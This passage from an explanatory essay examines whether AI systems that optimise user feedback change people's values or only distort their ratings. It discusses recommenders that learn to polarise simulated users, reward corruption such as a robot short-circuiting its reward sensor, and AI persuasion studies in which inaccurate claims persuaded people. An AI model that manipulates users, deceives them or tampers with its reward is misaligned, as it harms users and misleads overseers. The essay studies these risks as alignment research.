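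$$\text{outrage: } \frac{2\gamma^{10} - 1}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{reports: } \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}$$

Outrage yields more discounted reward when $\gamma^{10} > 0.75$, or when $\gamma$ is above about 0.972. An assistant that counts tomorrow's reward at 97% of today's would do best by serving Mira reports, and one that counts it at 98% would do best by changing what she wants. An engineer could easily pick either number without thinking about Mira's values.

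None of these calculations depends on whether Mira's new ratings are honest, so they apply equally to story F.

### Harmful influence over short horizons

Keeping the horizon short helps in some cases. A system can't learn a form of influence that takes longer than its horizon, and influence that starts with a loss, as in Mira's case, may not have time to make up for it. But a system with a short horizon also doesn't account for the later drawbacks of influence.

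Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait. A user at first responds better to clickbait than to ordinary news, but the clickbait leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations, and her later responses are worse. A recommender that looks only one step ahead serves clickbait because it doesn't account for those later responses. One with a longer horizon does, and favours ordinary news. If the interaction has a fixed end, the best plan is to serve news until the last step and then clickbait, because there are no later responses to worsen. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that its test was successful.

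The clickbait example shows that a short horizon can make harmful influence worthwhile, but it isn't a clear example of value change. The user may want good articles throughout and just stop expecting to find them there.

Lengthening the horizon can also replace one harm with another. A system can learn clickbait with a horizon of one step, but it can only learn to encourage addictive use with a longer one. Some influence is the better plan only over a middle range of horizons. In one of the paper's constructed cases, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing her gives −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influencing her yields the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the problem.

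It can even be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender chooses each video by predicting how long the user will watch for the rest of the session. It never plans ahead, but the company regularly retrains the predictor on data from the latest version, so the predictions come to reflect what the recommender tends to show later in the session. Choosing the video with the highest prediction then improves on the previous version, and this repeats with each round of retraining. Carroll and colleagues show that with accurate enough predictions, this process ends up with the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session. In the same way, a news assistant that chose each item by predicting Mira's total rating for the next two months could end up with a horizon well past day 40.

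They add that such predictions are hard to get right, that users and content keep changing, and that companies filter and reorder the results. All of this may weaken the effect, but in 2024 they considered how much to be an open question.

### A recommender that polarises simulated users

The examples so far show what the best plan would be, and a real learning algorithm might not find it. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether one would. In their causal diagram, $A_x$ is the recommendation at step $x$, $S_x$ is the system's record of the user's clicks, $R_x$ is the reward, and $\theta^T_x$ stands for the user's hidden interests. The designers want the system to earn reward by the first of these paths, but the second also exists:

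$$A_x \to S_{x+1} \to R_x$$

$$A_x \to \theta^T_{x+1} \to S_{x+2} \to R_{x+1}$$

A user can click on a recommendation because it suits her. The recommendation can also change her interests, which changes how she responds to the next one.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system can increase its expected reward through $\theta^T$. A trained system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have taught it to make if recommendations had no effect on the user's interests. They designed the simulation to look for exploitation.

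In each run, the recommender offers one user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. A simulated user consists of three probabilities of clicking, one for each source. These are the starting values for the five users in training:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
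| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans built in a rule based on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, her probability of clicking left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 0.75. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way, becoming more likely to click right-wing ones. The centrist's probabilities stay the same.

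The recommender learned through Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward for each action in each situation. After every step, it adjusts the estimate using the reward it just received and its highest estimate for the new situation. The recommender's only inputs were how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked. They did not include the type of user or the polarisation rule. The discount factor was 0.999, so a click on the last article counted almost as much as a click on the first.

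Industrial recommenders generally use deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action with a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans used basic Q-learning because it provably converges on the policy with the highest reward. A deep version might have converged on a harmless policy with a high reward even when a polarising one would have earned more.

They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each user. With both left-wing users, its strategy had three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the run, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the user's clicks revealed her leanings. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, although she was unlikely to click on them. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing articles, which she was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom it could not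 polarise, it mostly followed her initial preferences.

Retraining the recommender several times produced much the same policy each time. The recommender also used the three phases with users it had not been trained on, including an extreme left-wing user with a 50% chance of clicking left-wing articles and a 5% chance of clicking others.

A rough calculation shows why the middle phase can pay. Showing the strong-left user nothing but left-wing articles gives 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Now suppose that it takes $k$ right-wing articles to raise her probability of clicking left-wing ones to the maximum. Even if we ignore any extra clicks on the way up, showing those $k$ articles first and left-wing ones afterwards gives an average of

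$$0.1\,k + 0.75\,(30 - k)$$

clicks, which is more than 12 as long as $k$ is 16 or less. The recommender could spend more than half the run polarising her and still come out ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans don't give the average size of the polarisation factor, so this calculation doesn't tell us how many articles it took in their simulation.

They also compared the trained recommender with a simple alternative that recommended articles at random for the first third of the run, then only from the source with the best click rate so far. The alternative earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the trained recommender kept converging on a polarising policy even though one that didn't exploit polarisation did about as well. But about a third of the random articles come from the side the user opposes, so the alternative also incidentally polarises users. The comparison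 therefore doesn't show that a recommender could do as well without changing its users.

A more direct test would be to switch off the polarisation rule and retrain the recommender, as in the paper's definition of exploitation. The paper instead infers exploitation from the recommendations. This seems reasonable, because if click probabilities were fixed, showing a long run of right-wing articles to a user already identified as strongly left-wing would only lose clicks. The centrist is also a partial control, because the middle phase disappears for the one kind of user it couldn't affect.

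### The limits of simulated users

The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can learn to change its users without anyone giving it that goal, and that it will do so even when this lowers its short-term reward. It can't show how real people respond, since Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that polarised the users. They acknowledge that their environment is much simpler than a real platform. Nothing outside the recommender influences the simulated users, and no run is longer than 30 articles.

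The simulated users also have no values apart from their probabilities of clicking. The simulation is therefore evidence about changes in users' responses, but it can't distinguish a change in values, such as new political aims, from a false belief or a burst of anger.

Results can also depend heavily on how researchers assume people click. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) compares three clicking rules under one fixed recommendation policy. A user who keeps clicking at the same rate ends up as far as possible from her original opinion. If she gradually clicks less, she always returns to it. If she adjusts her clicking to how far her opinion has moved, she ends up within a set distance of it. A simulation therefore can't establish how vulnerable real users are unless its clicking rule comes from data on them.

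### Evidence from recommenders in use

Data from a live recommender come from real users instead of invented ones, but they may still not show what people want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a live video recommender whose developers added two corrections to its reinforcement learning. The first nearly tripled the number of candidate videos from outside the historically top ranks. The second increased watch time by 0.85% over the previous version. The developers started from the idea that today's recommendation affects the user's state tomorrow, but they did not isolate how much of the gain came from this effect. They also didn't measure viewers' tastes, so some tastes could have changed unnoticed, or the whole 0.85% could have come from choosing better videos for viewers whose tastes stayed the same.

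A lasting change in what someone clicks on may reflect a change in the recommender's estimate of her tastes rather than in her tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, examines what happens after a temporary intervention shows users more of some category of content. Suppose a recommender underestimates how much a user likes cookery videos. It rarely shows her any, so she has few chances to click on them, and the estimate stays low. If the recommender temporarily shows her more cookery videos, her clicks raise the estimate, and it keeps showing them after the boost ends.

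The user watched almost no cookery videos until the platform showed them to her, and now she watches them regularly. She may have acquired a taste for them, or she may have liked them all along. In Mira's case, there is evidence of what she wanted at the start, because she rated outrage pieces at −1 for ten days before her ratings changed. A recommender that records only clicks would not have that evidence.

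## Whether a causal diagram can tell the two apart

In both stories, Mira rates outrage pieces −1 for ten days and +1 from day 11. A causal diagram can include things the ratings leave out, such as her values, so it can show precisely how the stories differ. It is much harder to find out which story is true, because two diagrams with different accounts of her values can both fit every rating she will ever give.

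### Two diagrams with the same ratings

Let $A$ stand for the items the assistant has shown Mira, $Y$ for her rating of an outrage piece, and $V$ for its value to her. $D$ is the distortion, meaning the gap that flattery, pressure or deception opens between value and rating, so that $Y = V + D$. The stories then have these structures:

$$\text{story F: } A \to D \to Y \leftarrow V \qquad\qquad \text{story V: } A \to V \to Y \leftarrow D$$

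In story F, Mira's values $V$ stay at −1 while the assistant raises the distortion $D$ from 0 to 2. In story V, $D$ stays at 0 while the assistant raises $V$ from −1 to +1. Her rating is +1 in both stories. A mixture in which $V$ rises to 0 and $D$ rises to 1 would also produce that rating.

The assistant's records contain $A$ and $Y$ but neither $V$ nor $D$. If we remove the two hidden nodes and keep only the influence that passed through them, both diagrams reduce to

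$$A \to Y$$

The probabilities can match as well as the arrows. Write $do(a)$ for setting the assistant's behaviour to $a$, as an experimenter would, instead of just observing it. If only values change, the probability of a rating $y$ is

$$P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_v P(v \mid do(a))\, P(y \mid v)$$

A rival model can hold Mira's values at their starting level $v_0$ and set the distortion to $d = v - v_0$, with the probability that the first model gave to $v$. Every rating then has the same probability in both models. The construction also works in reverse and for whole histories of ratings, because the distortion can follow the same path as the values day by day. So every model in which only values change has an equivalent in which only the distortion changes, unless the modeller limits how values or distortions can behave. For example, a modeller who assumes that values never change within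 an hour can attribute a sudden jump in ratings to distortion.

Randomising the assistant's actions doesn't help tell the two stories apart. Suppose an experimenter recruits 1,000 people like Mira and tosses a coin to assign each of them to ten days of outrage pieces or ten days of ordinary news. On day 11, everyone rates the same outrage piece. Under both stories, the people who had seen outrage rate it +1 and the others rate it −1. The experiment would establish that the assistant's choices caused the difference of 2, rather than, say, a scandal that made everybody angry that week. But it measures the effect of $A$ on $Y$, which is the same in both stories, so recruiting more people would only make the measurement more precise.

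The rule about directed paths doesn't settle the question either. It excludes an incentive to control Mira's values in story F's diagram only because the modeller drew no arrow from $A$ to $V$, and we wanted to find out whether that arrow exists.

### What would separate them

If an experimenter could measure Mira's values directly, which are a hidden node in the diagram, a value of −1 on day 11 would mean story F and +1 would mean story V. But a questionnaire about her values produces another report, and the flattery that raised her ratings may also affect her answers. It's easier to look for causes of distortion, for instance by searching the assistant's messages for nagging. Finding nagging would make story F more plausible, but wouldn't show how much of the change in her ratings it caused.

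An experimenter could also try to intervene on the distortion. With $D$ held at 0 after the ten days of outrage, Mira would rate the next piece −1 in story F and +1 in story V. This might mean letting her rate in private with the assistant switched off. The intervention has to remove the whole distortion without changing her values. If the flattery has left her with a habit of pressing +1, switching off the assistant on day 11 won't remove the habit, and she will rate the next piece +1 in both stories. Waiting a few months might let the habit fade, but a newly acquired taste could fade in the same time.

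It may be more practical to find a second effect of her values that the distortion does not touch. Suppose that Mira sometimes buys a magazine at a station kiosk, where the assistant isn't present and nobody asks for a rating. Let $W$ be her choice of magazine. The assumption that makes $W$ useful is

$$P(w \mid do(a), do(v), do(d)) = P(w \mid do(v)) \quad \text{for all } a, v, d, w$$

In words, once we fix Mira's values, neither what the assistant showed her nor any distortion of her ratings affects which magazine she buys. In the diagram, every directed path from $A$ to $W$ must pass through $V$. The experimenter also needs to randomise $A$, or otherwise make sure that the people who saw outrage did not already differ from the rest.

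Say people like Mira choose an outrage magazine 10% of the time when they value outrage at −1 and 70% of the time when they value it at +1. Under Story F, both halves of the experiment would choose one 10% of the time. Under Story V, the half that had seen outrage would choose one 70% of the time and the other half 10%. If the halves differ, the assistant has changed people's values, because we assumed it could not affect their purchases any other way. If the halves do not differ, we can conclude that values stayed the same only if we also assume that a change of this size would have shown up at the kiosk. That assumption would fail if Mira always bought the cheapest magazine.

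The main assumption can fail in several ways. The assistant may have told Mira that journalists invent most in-depth reports. If she buys an outrage magazine because she believes this, she may still want what a truthful report would give her. Here a path runs from $A$ to $W$ through her beliefs, and the experimenter would mistake deception for value change. She might also choose outrage at the kiosk from a habit of approving it, or pick a magazine because she recognises its name from the assistant's feed. The experimenter could also miss a real change in her values. If she has come to enjoy outrage on her phone but not in print, her choice at the kiosk would not show it.

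Data on ratings and purchases can't verify this assumption. If the distortion can affect purchases as well as ratings, the earlier construction can again reproduce any pattern in both without any change in values. We have to justify the assumption with other evidence, such as knowledge of how the flattery worked and whom it could reach.

Adding more second effects can still make story F less believable. Suppose Mira also recommends outrage pieces to her sister, cancels a subscription to a serious newspaper and chooses outrage when she thinks nobody will know. A single distortion could formally explain all of this, but it becomes hard to explain why something that governs everything she chooses, in every setting, for years, counts as a distortion.

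### Inferring values from everything a person does

Ratings and magazines are small samples of Mira's behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even a complete record of what she would do in every possible situation would not settle what she wants.

They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. Given $R$, the planner outputs the person's policy $\pi$, a full description of what they would do in each situation, so $p(R) = \pi$. An observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly still has to infer $p$ and $R$ from it.

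Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$. This planner fits the observed behaviour whatever the person wants, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

This is worse than the ambiguities researchers already knew about. Doubling all the rewards, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is best, but this ambiguity is harmless because the order of preferences stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear if we can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. When the person may be irrational, more environments might not help, because an odd enough planner can account for whatever the person does in them.

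A natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them, and they find that this doesn't help either. Three absurd explanations fit any behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignores all wants and outputs the observed behaviour | 0 for everything |
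| Takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else |

Any explanation that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and these three contain hardly anything else, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also adds very little to a program. The explanation that Mira wants reports and pursues them sensibly is therefore about as simple as the explanation that she hates reports and always acts against her own wishes. Both results assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short to write.

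Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations of human behaviour are *more* complex than the absurd ones. One of their reasons is that a sensible explanation must describe each bias in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

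### Overridden or changed?

An appendix to their paper comes very close to Mira's case. An AI system can leave a person alone, or it can override them so that they behave exactly as someone with a different reward function would. Armstrong and Mindermann compare two planners and two reward functions. One planner is always rational, while the other is rational only if the system has left the person alone, and otherwise produces the new behaviour regardless of what the person wants. One reward function stays the same throughout, and the other switches to the new wants after the override. The person's behaviour fits three of the four combinations:

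| Planner | Wants after the override | Does it fit the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Rational throughout | New | Yes: the person's values changed |
| Rational only if left alone | Original | Yes: the system forced the behaviour |
| Rational only if left alone | New | Yes: the forced behaviour happens to match the new wants |
| Rational throughout | Original | No: the behaviour would have stayed the same |

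The top two rows correspond to story V and story F. Armstrong and Mindermann favour the second, and say that under any reasonable starting assumptions, the new wants are very unlikely to be the person's real ones. That is plausible for their extreme examples, which include drug injections and coercive brain surgery, but less plausible when someone's wants change after reading a good book. They define overriding in terms of regret, which is how much worse the person does, by a given reward function, than they could have done. They can therefore say when a system has overridden a person only after someone has chosen the reward function. They also note that the definition, awkwardly, counts failing to make an irrational person fully rational as overriding them.

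The ambiguity affects what a well-meaning assistant would do. Suppose Mira's assistant tries to serve her real wants at each moment, and thinks ten days of outrage would change her values with probability $q$ and only distort her ratings with probability $1-q$. After day 10, daily outrage would be worth $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ a day to her on average, compared with 0.5 for reports. Outrage is therefore better when $q$ is above 0.75, if we ignore any harm from the first ten days. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a much smaller probability could be enough if the system can choose which new wants to create. It could pick wants that are very easy to satisfy and hardly conflict with the old ones.

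### Assumptions that make inference possible

None of this rules out knowing what people want. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observing behaviour.

If we make the modest assumption that Mira rates honestly and sensibly before the assistant has had time to influence her, her early ratings establish that her initial value for outrage is −1. This also rules out a Mira who acts against all her wishes. But the assumption doesn't help with day 11, when the question is whether her ratings still follow from her wants in the same way.

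Another appendix shows how looking inside the decision process can help. A poker player with a strong hand has to call or fold. She may want to win money, or she may want her opponent to win so that he will like her. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, but either can lead her to call. She might call to win money, because her cards will probably win, or to please him, because his confident play convinces her that she will probably lose. Someone who could read the steps of her calculation could tell which aim she has.

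That works only if the observer knows what the parts of the calculation represent. A variable named "probability of winning" in a program may not track that probability, and variables in a brain have no names. So examining Mira's brain would count as measuring her values only if we already knew which brain activity represents them.

Existing methods also get their answers from assumptions about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Another method, which they call a promising first attempt, starts with a planner that is rational apart from random errors, then adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. But these methods model biases that people already have, not distortions that an AI system introduces while it is learning.

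Everitt and Hutter consider systems that treat the user's wants as a hidden quantity to be inferred. Such a system can't learn from its own data how wants give rise to feedback, because it never observes the true reward, so the designer has to specify this link. Designers often assume that users act roughly rationally in pursuit of the intended task, but this assumption doesn't describe feedback that the system has tampered with.

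### Recovering the truth from corrupted rewards

For distorted feedback, some positive results do exist. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give each state of the world $s$ a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. The agent sees only an observed reward

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

where $C_s$ is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

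Their first result is negative: the robot can't tell from the rewards it observes whether they are corrupted. Any true reward function $\dot R(s)$ can be replaced by $1 - \dot R(s)$, together with a corruption that undoes the change, and the robot's observations stay the same. If the robot observes 0.9 for baking a cake, the true reward may be 0.9 with no corruption, or it may be 0.1 with a corruption that turns 0.1 into 0.9. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, so if it earns a true reward of 80 over 100 steps in one, it earns 20 in the other.

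This limits how well any agent can do. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest true totals that any policy could earn in the first world, and $G$ the agent's total there. The agent falls short of the best possible total by $M - G$ in the first world and by $G - m$ in the mirror world. The two shortfalls add up to $M - m$, so in at least one world the agent falls short by at least half of that. The result assumes that every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Armstrong and Mindermann use it to show that an agent that knows a person's behaviour but not their reward function faces the same kind of loss.

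Limiting the amount of corruption does not by itself prevent large losses. Even when only a few states can be corrupt, the agent can reach every state and most states have fairly high rewards, Everitt and colleagues find cases where the agent loses $1 - 1/n$ per step on average, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the loss is 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. The same happens, with almost any starting beliefs, to an agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, because it cannot learn which observations to distrust.

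What helps is information about a state from somewhere else. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns about the shower only while standing in the shower, where its sensor is broken. If it can ask someone about showers while it is in the kitchen, the fault no longer affects the answer. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function if, for every state, at least one of these conditions holds:

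- The agent can observe the state's reward from a place that is certainly free of corruption.
- The agent can observe it from more than $2q$ places, of which at most $q$ are corrupt.

The second condition works by majority vote. If at most one place is corrupt, observing from three is enough, because at least two of the observations will be correct. The theorem also requires that the agent can reach every place it needs to observe from.

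Like the magazine kiosk, this relies on a source that the distortion does not reach. The paper also constructs a case where no such source exists. An agent watches a person in two states and tries to infer which one the person prefers. In state 2, the person always appears to act like someone who wants to stay there. Either the person does want to stay, or the person prefers state 1 and the agent systematically misreads the person's actions in state 2. Both hypotheses predict a 50% chance of leaving state 2 after the action the agent sees. The person's actions have no effect in state 1, so watching there provides no evidence. An agent that considers misreading unlikely will stay in state 2 forever, which is the worst possible outcome if it is wrong.

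Everitt and colleagues also show that an agent can limit its losses without working out which rewards are corrupt, by choosing at random among many states with high observed rewards. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the same favourable assumptions about the environment hold, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step on average.

All of these results assume that each state has a single, unchanging true reward. That assumption is reasonable for a broken sensor and fits story F, but it doesn't fit story V. Suppose an experimenter asks Mira about outrage pieces on 40 days, ten before her ratings change and 30 after. Most of her answers are +1 in both stories. In story F the majority is wrong, because the assistant has corrupted three quarters of the observations and the condition for the vote fails. In story V every answer was correct on the day she gave it, so a vote among them measures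 only how often the experimenter asked before and after the change.

One could include Mira's values in the state of the world, so that "outrage piece for the original Mira" and "outrage piece for the changed Mira" are different states that can have different true rewards. But then someone has to choose the second state's true reward, because the mathematics works equally well with −1 or +1. Her new rating counts as corrupt if they choose −1 because the original Mira would object, and as accurate if they choose +1 because she now likes what she gets.

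### Choosing the node that represents values

A causal diagram can separate feedback corruption from value change only after the modeller has decided which node represents the person's values. Similarly, Everitt and Hutter state that an agent's tampering with its own reward function "cannot be determined in a standard MDP" (Markov decision process).

A standard model of the grid world can treat the settings of the squares that flip the agent's rewards as an ordinary part of the world, like the position of a rock. The reward is then a fixed function of the whole world, including the squares, and an agent that steps on a square and collects rocks is doing its task well. To call this tampering, the modeller has to specify that the squares represent the agent's reward function, and list the conditions under which the designers expect that function to end up matching the intended one, such as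 the agent not avoiding the user and not stepping on the squares. These additions don't change the moves or the rewards.

Everitt and Hutter's point also applies to changes in human values, although they were not discussing those. If a modeller treats whatever makes Mira press +1 as an ordinary part of the world, the assistant is just getting better at earning good ratings. If the modeller calls it her judgement of the assistant's work, the same arrows describe feedback corruption, and if the modeller calls it her values, they describe value change.

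The dynamic-reward model of Carroll and colleagues includes a node for the person, but it doesn't separate the two cases either, because deceiving Mira, upsetting her and changing her tastes all change the same variable, her cognitive state $\theta$. Their appendix informally defines a person's reward function as the output of a state-of-the-art method for learning how the person would currently evaluate any step. If flattery affects the answers this method relies on, the distorted result is her reward function under this definition, and story F counts as a change in her reward function. A method that corrected for the flattery would avoid this, but building one requires solving the problem of the two diagrams.

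Even if we knew that a person's values had changed, we could not tell from the model's structure whether the system had done anything wrong. Carroll and colleagues call a model normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The example of Bob and the conspiracy theories is ambiguous because the original Bob never wants to see such material and the influenced Bob always does. The structure is enough to establish that the two disagree, but not which of them should prevail.

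Many readers will feel sure that the original Bob should. But the example of Diana and her AI trainer has the same formal structure, and many people will side with the person Diana becomes. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to identify the correct objective from the formal structure alone. Adding the person's cognitive state to the state of the world doesn't resolve this, since the modeller still has to choose whose evaluation counts. Distinguishing Bob from Diana requires facts that the model omits, such as whether the material was true and whether the person could have refused it, and a moral view about why those facts matter.

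## Whether tests on people can tell the two apart

Researchers who suspect Mira's assistant can do more than look at her ratings. They can switch the assistant off, tell her what it did, or find out what she would pay for an outrage piece. None of these tests reveals her values directly, because anything she does is consistent with some account of what she wants, however odd. But if Mira reacts roughly as other people do, we should expect different results under stories F and V.

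### Five tests

| Test | Story F: only her feedback changed | Story V: her values changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the influence and wait | Her ratings of outrage pieces return to −1 | They stay at +1 |
| Disclose what the assistant did | Her ratings return to −1 once she knows | They stay at +1, even if she resents how it happened |
| Ask anonymously or through another evaluator | Her private ratings are −1 | Her private ratings are also +1 |
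| Offer a choice that costs her something | She won't give up money or time for outrage pieces | She will, if the price is low enough |
| Try new cases | The shift is limited to what she rates for the assistant | She also likes outrage pieces on other subjects and from other sources |

Waiting to see whether a change lasts works best for detecting pressure, because the effect of pressure usually ends when the assistant stops applying it. It works badly for detecting deception, because a false belief can last as long as a changed value. *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* reports an experiment in which researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children, then looked for changes in their behaviour up to four months later. A significant minority came to believe the story, although they had denied it at first. Someone who avoids egg salad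 for this reason behaves just like someone who has lost the taste for it. Waiting can also make a real change in taste look like corrupted feedback, because the new taste may fade.

Disclosure can correct a false belief, but it is also a new influence. Mira may be so angry to learn what the assistant did that she swears off outrage pieces she had truly come to enjoy. Or she may defend her ratings to avoid looking gullible. Researchers can reduce this problem by first correcting the false claims without saying that they came from the assistant, and only later revealing what the assistant did.

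Anonymity removes the pressure to please the assistant, but Mira's false beliefs still affect her answers to a private questionnaire. A second evaluator helps when the question has a right answer. If the assistant has fooled one person about whether a computer program works, another person with more time can run it. But when the question is whether Mira likes outrage pieces, her sister's opinion of them can't replace her own.

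If Mira pays for a piece, it is less likely that she is merely being polite, but people also pay for things because of false beliefs, as the buyer of the useless insomnia supplement does. If she refuses to pay, she may still have the new taste, but too weakly to justify the price. Someone who values a piece at +1 won't buy it if the money is worth 2 to her.

Testing people on new cases has the same weaknesses as watching what Mira buys at the magazine kiosk. A false belief can affect their choices in new cases as easily as a value can, and a real new taste may be too narrow to affect those choices.

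### Waiting for months

Most of the evidence from retesting people after a delay comes from studies of political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 language models, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation in which the model tried to move them towards one side. These persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the last of three experiments, the most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o, moved people by 11.76 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. In the first experiment, 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained when the researchers contacted participants again a month later.

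A later project waited longer before asking people for their views again. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy before and after a typed conversation. The control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. In September 2026, 2,782 people from these three experiments rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations.

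| | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as inattention or as people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, though the researchers preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up. It doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared. Some participants may have been polite, some may have forgotten the arguments, and some may have changed their minds and later changed them back.

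The average also doesn't show how many people changed. A lasting effect of 1.9 points could mean that everyone moved by 1.9, or that one person in ten moved by 19 and nobody else moved. The second is much more serious for someone worried about value change. To tell which happened, researchers would need to compare individual changes with the ordinary drift in people's answers over the same months.

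One conversation is also a poor model of Mira's situation, since she uses her assistant every day. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. So a small effect ten months after a single chat is weak evidence that daily use for ten months would be harmless.

### Changed beliefs behind changed attitudes

Even a lasting change in someone's support for a policy need not be a change in values. People usually support policies for their expected consequences. As a rough model,

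$$\text{support} = \sum_i p_i\, v_i$$

where $p_i$ is how likely the person thinks the policy is to bring about consequence $i$, and $v_i$ is how much they want that consequence. Suppose someone cares about free bus travel only because it might clean up the air. She values cleaner air at 10 and thinks free buses have a 30% chance of achieving it, so her support is 3. If a chatbot convinces her that the chance is 60%, her support rises to 6. It would also rise to 6 if she came to value cleaner air at 20. Her agreement with the policy would be the same in both cases, and so would her vote.

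The persuasion studies point mostly towards $p$. In the 2025 experiments, the best strategy was to give people facts and evidence, which moved them by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral outlook did worse than the plain instruction. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than coached debaters. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

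The correlation doesn't prove that people changed their minds because they believed the claims. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a large number of arguments may make a case look strong, or raise the chance that a person hears the one argument that appeals to them. But it would be odd for facts about a policy to have such a large effect if the conversations mainly changed what people wanted.

Many of these beliefs may have been false. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had already found in 2025 that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In one of those methods, which closely resembles training on feedback, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations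 to predict how far each reply would shift a person's stated opinion, then had the chatbot choose the highest-scoring of at least 12 possible replies. This made two open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. The reward model learned only from stated opinions, so a reply that gave someone a false belief could score as well as one that changed their values.

The natural test would be to tell people which claims were false and ask for their ratings again. If support for the policy returned to its old level, the false claims had caused the change. If support stayed high, researchers would still have to check that people had accepted the corrections.

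### When a changed belief passes the tests

Correcting people's beliefs can itself have lasting and wide effects. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports experiments in which participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with counterevidence to their particular reasons, while others talked to the model about something unrelated. The main analyses cover 2,044 believers in the corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026. Discussing the theory with the model reduced belief in it by about 20%.

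The reduction remained at a two-month follow-up. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too, and people changed what they said they intended to do about conspiracies. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and the rest as misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a summary of the study as first published.

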